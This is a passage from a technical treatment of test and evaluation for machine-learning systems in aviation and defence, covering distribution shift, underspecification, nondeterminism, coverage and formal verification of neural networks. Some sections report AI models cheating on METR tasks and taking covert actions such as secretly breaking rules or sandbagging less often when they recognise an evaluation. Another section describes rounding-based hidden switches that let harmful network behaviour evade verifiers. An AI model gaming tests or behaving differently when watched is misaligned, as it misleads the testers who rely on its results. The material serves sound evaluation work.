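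### Rebuilding a famous test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that repeated the procedure used to produce its test images. The researchers took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels under the same instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

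Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

Chance could not explain this, because a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Overuse of the old test set was a more serious suspect. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. In percentage points, the ImageNet scores lay close to the line

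$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2 .$$

For a network that scored 78.3% on the original test, the formula gives 66.7%, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

The remaining explanation was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues could recover almost exactly the original scores by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so a small choice in cleaning the data changed accuracy by about as much as five years of research had. In flight-test terms, they had tried to refly the same test point with no databand to check their conditions against.

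### Shifts from real use

Conditions usually change more than that once a model is deployed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the conditions change as they do in practice. This table lists five of them.

| Task | Change of conditions | Comparison score | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A hospital absent from training | 93.2% | 70.3% |
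| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting heads of wheat | From Europe to North America | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing computer code (method and class names) | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

A low score in a new place may only mean that the task is harder there. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count. For the satellite and wheat rows, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model partly on data from the new conditions and tested it there too. Its score is the comparison score, so the gap measures how much lower the score is without that training data. The tumour row has no such control, so some of its 23-point gap could come from the task being harder at the new hospital.

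In the satellite data, the differences between regions appeared only when the images also came from later years. A tester who varied the region and the year one at a time would have missed the worst case.

The table does not measure how often a shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including one in object recognition for driving in different locations. They also tried three training methods designed to resist shifts, but these clearly helped only on the toxic comments. The best method there raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%, still far below the average of 92%.

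Much smaller changes can lower a language model's accuracy. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), rewording the template of a simple sentence-completion task cut accuracy from 98% to 71%, and adding typing errors to a question about prices cut it from 96% to 80%. Lengthening the prompt in another task lowered accuracy by one point. It would be hard to guess from descriptions of the changes which would reduce accuracy most and which least.

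### Equal scores, different models

Training starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. The 50 copies scored nearly the same on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

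| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Household objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If a contract required 20% accuracy on heavily pixelated images, roughly half the copies would probably fail, and their standard scores would not help predict which ones. D'Amour and colleagues call the training procedure underspecified because many different models are equally acceptable given the data and the standard test, and the seed determines which one training produces.

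The copies' scores vary most on images so degraded that every copy does badly. On ObjectNet, their average scores barely differ, but two copies gave different answers to 51% of the images, compared with 25% of standard images in the same classes. A much larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, scored far better on every stress test, though its copies' scores still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

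The same thing happened with a system built to detect diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, although the new set had only 287 images. For two of the copies, the team also plotted the predicted probability of disease against how often patients had it. The two copies' curves nearly coincided for each of the four camera types used in training but differed for the new one.

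Koh and colleagues found less underspecification. Across their datasets, except two that are scored on small groups, retrained copies varied by an average of 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 points without it. They suggest that training on data from many sources and using a separate set of shifted data to choose between models may have helped. Developers therefore seem able to reduce the risk of underspecification, at least where they can collect such data.

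When a system is updated, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference can count old missions in full only if certain that the new version is no worse than the old. An equal score on the old test only weakly supports that belief, since changing the seed alone can alter how a model behaves outside that test. Similarly, Cody explains in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems* that data held back from training can show that the learning algorithm works as intended, but not that a particular learned model will perform well across its operating conditions.

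### When performance follows the test score

The line that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored them under original and shifted conditions. They stretched both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the models then fell along a straight line:

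$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + b .$$

The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores across 1,060 models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% across 162 models on the satellite images. Changing the network size, training length or amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens. In the model, two classes are round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and moves their centres in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the move has little effect. They prove that for linear classifiers the deviation from a straight line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$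 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on the original test scores about 82% after the shift, and one that scores 99% scores about 95%.

This is compatible with the result for the 50 copies that differed only by seed, because Miller and colleagues compared weak and strong models over a wide range of scores, while the 50 copies had almost the same score on the original test. At a slope of about 1.1, as on the rebuilt ImageNet, a spread of 0.1 points on the original test would account for about 0.1 points on the new one, so the copies' spread of 2.4 points on pixelated images must come from something else. A line can therefore separate good models from poor ones without helping to choose between two good ones with similar scores.

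The linear relationship also fails completely on some shifts. On the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to 95% on a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter. On CIFAR-10, the results for simulated fog fell almost perfectly on a line, but for ordinary random noise a line explained only 44% of the variation. When the researchers reshaped the noise to match the images' pattern of correlations, the figure rose to 93%, as their theory predicted. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not.

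The theory also assumes that the shift is independent of the model. If an adversary who knows the model chooses the direction of the shift, the relationship can be highly non-linear. The line is therefore least dependable against an enemy who studies the system and adapts his camouflage to it.

Nobody can yet predict for which natural shifts the scores will follow a line, so testers have to check by scoring several models on labelled data from the new conditions. This saves no work if they have only one model to test, but it could help with updates. A developer who has scored a dozen versions in the desert could use the line to forecast the thirteenth version's desert score from its standard score, provided the new version did not come from a different kind of pre-training.

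### What an average can hide

Recent work disputes how reassuring such lines are. The concern is spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the training data but misleads elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and may call any animal on grass a cow. Relying more on the grass would raise the standard score but lower the score in other settings, so the line would slope downwards. Upward lines on benchmarks therefore seemed to be evidence that such patterns are rare in practice.

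Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the upward line often results from averaging. Suppose an update raises a detector's standard score from 90% to 94%. In the desert, its accuracy rises from 80% to 88% on four-fifths of the images and falls from 70% to 50% on the rest. The desert average still rises from 78% to 80.4%, so a tester who plots only averages misses the fall.

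Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for groups of examples on which models with better standard scores do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, some making up more than half of the test set. An optimiser searching for a bad subset will tend to find one, so the result would mean little if the groups were arbitrary. The researchers report that the groups are semantically coherent. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models most often get wrong, to avoid mistaking hard cases for spurious ones. Like the line itself, the method requires labelled data from the new conditions.

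Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shifts, meaning shifts that reverse a misleading pattern. If so, the field's evidence is skewed in both directions, because the WILDS collection left out shifts that did no damage and other collections lack the harmful ones. A tester therefore can't use either kind of collection to estimate how likely the next deployment is to go badly.

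### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labelling data is expensive, researchers have looked for signs of trouble in unlabelled data. One of the better signs is disagreement between models. When two copies give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error must be at least half their rate of disagreement. For the 50 ImageNet copies, this minimum is 8% on the standard images and 25% on ObjectNet. Their real error rates were 24% and 74%. The disagreement correctly shows that ObjectNet is much harder, but it does not reveal most of the errors because the copies often make the same mistake.

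*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods of this kind. In its tests, agreement ranked models in nearly the right order under shift, with rank correlations of 0.979 on cell images and 0.926 on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects. A correct ranking can help a buyer choose between models, but it can't show that any of them meets a requirement. *ALSA* (2025) estimates the accuracy itself. Its error stayed below 10 points on every dataset tested, while the rival methods exceeded that on at least one, though the paper acknowledges that no method can be right under all conditions.

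Other signs that a test score will carry over are weaker. One is how closely new inputs resemble the training data, as judged by the model's internal representation of them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this on radar images with 50 trained copies of a classifier. The share of familiar-looking images correlated reliably with accuracy on only one of four datasets, and the correlation there was about 0.3, which explains roughly a tenth of the variation. A model's confidence can also mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a language model through training and measured its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct text. Perplexity mostly improved along with accuracy on familiar data, but on shifted data the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

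Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same difficulty. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 trained models, detection improved as accuracy rose to the level of an ordinary baseline network, then declined very slightly as accuracy rose further. A detector's own test score may not carry over either. Researchers often tune detectors on part of a shifted dataset and test them on the rest. When *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) withheld the whole dataset from tuning, the reported gains from more elaborate detectors disappeared.

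### Running the same test twice

All these comparisons assume that a score is repeatable. Berk Atil and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times each on eight common tasks, with the models' built-in randomness switched off so that they should give the same answers every time. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task. They also calculated one score from the best of the ten answers to each question and another from the worst. The gap between the two scores reached 70%.

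The variation probably comes from the way companies run the models. A computer rounds when it adds, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on which other users' requests share the processor. When two candidate words are almost tied, this small difference can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later word. Atil and colleagues heard from people in the industry that sharing processors may be essential to using them efficiently, so the variation is unlikely to go away soon.

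For short answers, testers can treat this as they treat scatter in flight data and average over more runs. Long tasks are harder, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out, because each output becomes the next input. If a system gets each step right with probability $p$ and every step has to be right, it completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P = p^n, \qquad \frac{dP}{P} = n\,\frac{dp}{p} .$$

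A small relative change in $p$ is therefore multiplied by the number of steps. A system that succeeds on 99% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that succeeds on 98% completes it 13% of the time. A test of 300 single steps is too small to distinguish those two systems reliably, because its margin of error is about one point.

Runs can also diverge without anything going wrong. If two runs make the same choice at each step 98% of the time, they follow the same path through 50 steps only 36% of the time, so a tester who replays a failed mission will usually see a different run.

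The formula treats steps as independent, but in real systems one step can affect another. An agent may notice and repair its own mistake, or an early mistake may make later ones more likely. Testers therefore need to run the whole task many times, which requires far more resources than testing its steps. The same study lists measured run-to-run variance among the narrower claims that testers could still support for such agents if the methods mature.

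### Coverage of the network and of its inputs

Software engineers record which lines of a program their tests have executed, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Neuron coverage, the equivalent measure for neural networks, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input has activated above some threshold.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak, because a neuron has no separate job in the way that a line of code does. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, altered existing attack programs to produce test images with higher coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects found, less natural images and a more lopsided set of predictions. Only successful attacks counted as defects, so the experiment does not rule out a link between coverage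 and failures in ordinary use. It does give testers good reason not to pursue coverage for its own sake.

Combinatorial coverage of input factors doesn't require access to the network, and it has worked well in ordinary software. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, cite studies in which interactions among six or fewer inputs accounted for most failures. With ten factors at ten levels each, covering every combination of levels for any six factors takes at least a million tests, compared with at least 100 for any two. A million tests would be feasible in a simulator that renders images, but not for a flight-test squadron.

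For learning systems the evidence is much thinner. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody and colleagues, 2022) used combinations of simple features to choose test sets of handwritten digits. The chosen sets were more demanding for the models, but handwritten digits are about the easiest problem in the field. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the method works only as well as the tester's list of factors. For example, a detector that recognized cows by the grass around them would pass a test covering every combination of breed, distance and daylight if all the photographs showed grass.

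### Test articles that respond to being tested

An airframe can get a good test result only by flying well, but some AI systems can also get one by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

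A cheating run passes a task in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Testers can score it as a failure or a success, or discard it, and scoring it as a failure gives the lowest estimate. The choice can matter so much because METR fits a curve to success against task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. If the cheating is concentrated among the longest tasks, the way testers score a few runs determines the horizon. METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three figures is in the range it considers reliable.

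Which figure is right depends on what the test should predict, so more trials would not settle the disagreement. A user who needs the job done as specified should count cheating as failure. Anyone who discards the runs in which the model cheated is assuming that it would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on comparable ones, which nobody observed.

A system may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 test environments. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes mentioned that they seemed to be in an evaluation. The researchers varied this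 awareness experimentally and found that models took covert actions less often when they had it.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 3% of the runs it does not identify as tests and never in the runs it does. If it identifies 90% of tests, the expected failure rate in testing is 0.3%, and there is a 41% chance that 300 test runs will all be clean. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1%, but the rate in real use could be 3% because the test runs do not resemble the missions.

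Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reduce its covert actions, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. They could not rule out that part of the fall came from the model recognising the tests.

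## Inspecting and proving properties of the network itself

A model can recognise that it is being tested only while it is running. Engineers can also analyse a network's parameters directly, without running it. For some networks, they can prove what the output will be for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. The Department of Defense recommends such formal methods as a complement to physical testing. Inspectors of safety-critical software have long read the program as well as running it.

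### Tracing requirements to code

DO-178C is the main document behind the approval of airliner software. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), it sets out the development process and the verification work for each of five levels, from A (most critical) to E. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178C's traceability principle requires developers to trace every requirement to lines of code and every line back to a requirement. This shows that nothing required is missing and that no line is there without a reason. The document also calls for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. At level B, the tests must take every branch both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a branch can by itself change which way the branch goes.

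Suppose a collision-avoidance program must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead and within a mile. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the lines that check the distance and the bearing, and test that branch with a few inputs on either side of each limit. An inspector can then read the rest of the code to check that nothing overrides it.

If a neural network does the same job, the program that runs it is little more than a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A single input executes every line, and it normally takes the only interesting branch both ways because some results along the way are negative and others positive. Coverage is then complete after one test, but the inspector learns almost nothing about the advisories. Tracing the code to requirements doesn't help either, because each line traces to a requirement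 such as "multiply these two matrices", while the requirement about the aircraft dead ahead depends on thousands of parameters acting together. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap in the current certification process.

In a project on a runway detector, the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean looked for a substitute for conventional traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarises their advice, which splits verification into three parts. First, developers should be able to trace the data to its origins and show that it covers the intended operations. Second, they should show that training is repeatable and converges. Third, they should verify the trained model's performance and operational guarantees. Only this third part concerns what the finished network does. The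 approach restores traceability from the requirements to the data, but not through training.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification of a network $f$ starts with a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of permitted outputs, and asks whether

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

A verifier is a program that searches for an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof covers infinitely many conditions without assuming smooth behavior between test points.

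The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0,z)$, leaving a positive $z$ unchanged and turning a negative one into zero. Fixing which case applies to each unit makes the network a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, which for 300 units is about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

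A tiny network, adapted from one of theirs, shows how verifiers get around this. The input $x$ is an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of a taxiway's centre line, negative if it is to the left. The output $y$ is the size of a steering correction:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2 .$$

The requirement is that $y$ stays at or below 1.5 whenever the aircraft is within a metre of the line.

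Interval bounds track the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the requirement, even though the requirement is true, because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together. In the actual network, $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $x=1$ and $h_2$ only at $x=-1$.

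Splitting the proof into two cases fixes this. If $x$ is positive or zero, $h_2$ is 0 and $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $y=-x$, which is also at most 1. Both cases meet the requirement, which completes the proof.

Often a verifier can avoid the split by bounding each unit with a straight line. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

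$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} .$$

In this example, the method gives $h_1\le(1+x)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y\le1$, so keeping track of $x$ rules out the impossible combination. The leading tools compute such bounds on graphics processors, and split a unit into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### The collision-avoidance networks

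Katz and colleagues tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advisory for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large to fit comfortably in certified avionics. They trained 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a bad advisory in a situation that wasn't simulated.

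The team checked ten properties. Two of them concerned an intruder directly ahead, and the verifier proved on 42 networks that "clear of conflict" would never be the advisory. The first took just under eight hours for all the networks together, and the second took about three and a half. Another property, about a distant and slower intruder, took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on four more. That proof needed about 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$. After the tool had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled the rest.

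The proofs took much longer as the input region grew. For one input, proving that the advisory would not change took six seconds when each number in it could vary by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could vary by up to 0.1.

While trying to prove a property of one network, the verifier found an input where the advisory contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already exposed this fault, and the developers intended to fix it by retraining.

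### Sizes and success rates in 2026

Researchers have run a competition for neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven. The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question.

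The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions concern very small networks that screen sentences for chatbots, and without those questions the figure is 91%. The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
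| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Object recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks once took days but is now routine. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

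Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the winner settled every question about it, though there were only 18 and some let just one pixel change. When the input changes only slightly, most units stay in the same case, so the verifier has fewer cases to split. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify for their size because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation. The two in the competition are deliberately shallow and narrow versions with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while the Department of Defense notes that large language models may have billions.

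The success rates also depend on how the organisers and entrants chose the questions. For the transformers, they removed images for which a simple attack found a counterexample and images that a basic method could verify. A success rate of 61.5% therefore applies only to the remaining images, not to all images.

One group did publish figures for whole test sets, using networks trained to be easy to verify. On 10,000 small photographs, one network classified 83.5% correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier also proved that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to two of the 255 grey levels. For 6.6%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. When the developers trained the same kind of network to withstand changes of eight grey levels, its accuracy fell to 57.2% and the share of photographs with a proof fell to 35.5%. These guarantees are far larger than the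 one obtained earlier by multiplying the layers' separate bounds, but training for them makes the network less accurate.

Verifiers can have bugs too. Five of the thirteen tools returned at least ten answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and one returned 955, largely because of a late programming error. Even the winner had one wrong answer, on a set of questions built to contain hidden counterexamples. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check, and the organisers normally mark one as wrong only when another tool produces a working counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but the selection process had removed most questions with counterexamples, so that set was unlikely to expose a false proof.

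The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Trust in such a tool has to come from checking its output, so Ladner and colleagues aim in the long term to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

### Requirements that nobody can write as a formula

ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are physical quantities, so "close and dead ahead" can be written as a range of distances and a range of bearings. A camera's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a truck. Most vision problems in the competition therefore concern a particular photograph and small changes to its pixels. A proof then shows that the network's answer stays the same under those changes, but a tester also wants to know whether the network handles other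 images correctly.

One way around this is to describe the change in physical terms and calculate the resulting pixels. The competition includes a set of networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves. The winner produced proofs for 93 of the 100 questions in this set, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another method is to join the network to an image generator. In one set of questions, the generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs, and checks that the output stays within a margin of a simple linear model. This closely resembles a flight-test comparison of measurement with prediction, but it covers a whole region instead of one point. The winner proved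 that the property held in 59 of the 60 questions and disproved it in the other. The proofs cover only views that the generator can produce, so the network remains untested on anything it never draws, such as a puddle or a parked tug.

A formula can also be the wrong requirement. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties stated that for a distant, slower intruder, "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score. It failed on 35 networks. The team then judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The proof attempt taught them something about the networks, but it also shows how easily engineers can revise a requirement to fit the behaviour they find. A certifier would want to know whether they set the requirement before or after seeing that behaviour.

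Finally, a proof about advisories is not a proof that aircraft stay apart. That depends on how the aircraft respond and where they are a few seconds later. Katz and colleagues left that step to future work. The 2026 competition includes questions that combine a controller with a model of the vehicle's motion, and the winner settled all 92 of them in two such sets. The networks there have a few thousand parameters at most, and in one set a small network stands in for the physics of a quadrotor, so the result is only as good as that approximation. (Proofs about a simple backup controller avoid much of this difficulty, because the backup can be far simpler than the network it guards.)

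### Rounding

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in their own verifier meant its results were not fully guaranteed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that violated a verifier's claim that a network was robust. They also built networks that led a second kind of verifier to wrong conclusions.

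Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier fixes only part of the problem, because the deployed network also rounds, in a way that depends on the machine. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because the format cannot hold 16,777,217. In double precision it comes to 1. Subtracting first gives 1 even in single precision, so the order of operations matters too. An attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch that turns on harmful behaviour only on one type of machine. The network then resembles a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

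These are deliberate attacks, so an honest developer has less reason to worry. Rounding errors are normally tiny, and a property that holds with a comfortable margin is likely to survive them. Developers can also keep the processor, precision and order of operations fixed. Interval arithmetic that follows the same order and precision then gives a valid bound on the deployed network's result. This control is possible on an aircraft's computer, but usually not in a shared data centre. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

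### After retraining

A proof covers only one particular set of parameters, so it no longer applies once retraining changes them. In the taxiway example, doubling both output weights would raise the largest correction from 1 to 2 and violate the requirement.

When a network is small enough and its requirements are written as formulas, proof is the evidence that developers can most easily renew after a declared update, because they can run the verifier again. At 116 seconds each, all 186 ACAS Xu questions take at most six hours on one machine. Nobody can repeat a long series of test missions with so little effort. A system that learns in service would need a new proof after every change, before the changed version could act.

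Reusing part of the old proof could save time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of cases that the verifier has shown to be impossible, so it can skip them later. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster, but only across related questions about the same network. The records remain valid when the new question narrows the old one, but that argument does not extend to new parameters. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites other methods for changed networks, including ones that transfer proofs between approximate versions of a network and ones that verify a network repeatedly as its weights shift.

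Engineers can also allow for the change in advance by proving the property for every set of weights within some distance of the current ones. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse changes to weights. If each of the four weights in the taxiway example may move by up to 10%, the correction never exceeds $1.1\times1.1=1.21$, so any update within that limit still meets the requirement of 1.5. Deep networks leave much less room for change, because a 10% increase would multiply the output by 6.7 if it compounded through 20 layers.

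### Explanations as test evidence

A verifier treats the network as a very large formula, and testers can use it without understanding how the network works. Interpretability research tries to provide that understanding by identifying the quantities a network computes internally and how they lead to its output. If it succeeds, it would give testers clues to the cause of a network's failure, like those they already get from an airframe.

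An explanation of a network's behavior becomes test evidence when it predicts which inputs will make the network fail, before anyone has checked the answers. Without such predictions, even a convincing explanation can be useless to a tester. Predicting a failure that ordinary testing had missed would be most valuable.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the source of the earlier figures on reworded prompts, tests a version of this idea. Suppose a language model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. Researchers might suspect that it first checks whether the price is above the lower limit and then whether it is below the upper one. To test this, they run the model on one price, replace the relevant internal value with the one from a run on another price, and see whether the answer changes as their account implies.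 If it does, the value helps cause the answer and isn't merely correlated with it.

The study uses such values to predict whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. One method tests whether the expected mechanism is still operating on that prompt, and the other predicts correctness from the internal values. On unfamiliar prompts, both predicted errors better than methods based on features without a causal role.

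That would help when labelled data from new conditions is scarce, because testers could pick out doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. But the method requires someone to have already found the mechanism for the task, and a short question about prices is much easier to analyse than a decision to engage a target. The comparison was with other ways of predicting errors, so it doesn't show how many of those errors a thorough behavioural test would have found. Researchers would also have to confirm that the mechanism is still there after retraining.

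## Flight trials and simulation

A proof about a network's outputs does not cover the air, hydraulics and slack linkages between a command and the resulting motion, so engineers test the controller and the aircraft together in flight. Three American research aircraft are useful examples: the X-15, whose control system adjusted itself in flight; the NF-15B, which carried neural networks that learned in flight; and the X-62A, which is flown by agents trained in simulation.

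### The X-15's self-adjusting controls

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that dropped from under a bomber's wing at 45,000 feet and could climb above 350,000. A small movement of its tail turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing at the top of the climb. Controls tuned for one condition would have been far too weak or too violent in the other.

The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, a self-tuning system that NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple reference model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate. The system compared this with the measured rotation and moved the tail by the difference multiplied by a factor called the gain. A high gain corrects errors quickly, but above a critical value each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates.

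The MH-96 kept the gain near this critical value by raising it until the controls began to tremble slightly, then lowering it if the trembling grew. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the rule in terms of a single quantity:

$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set} .$$

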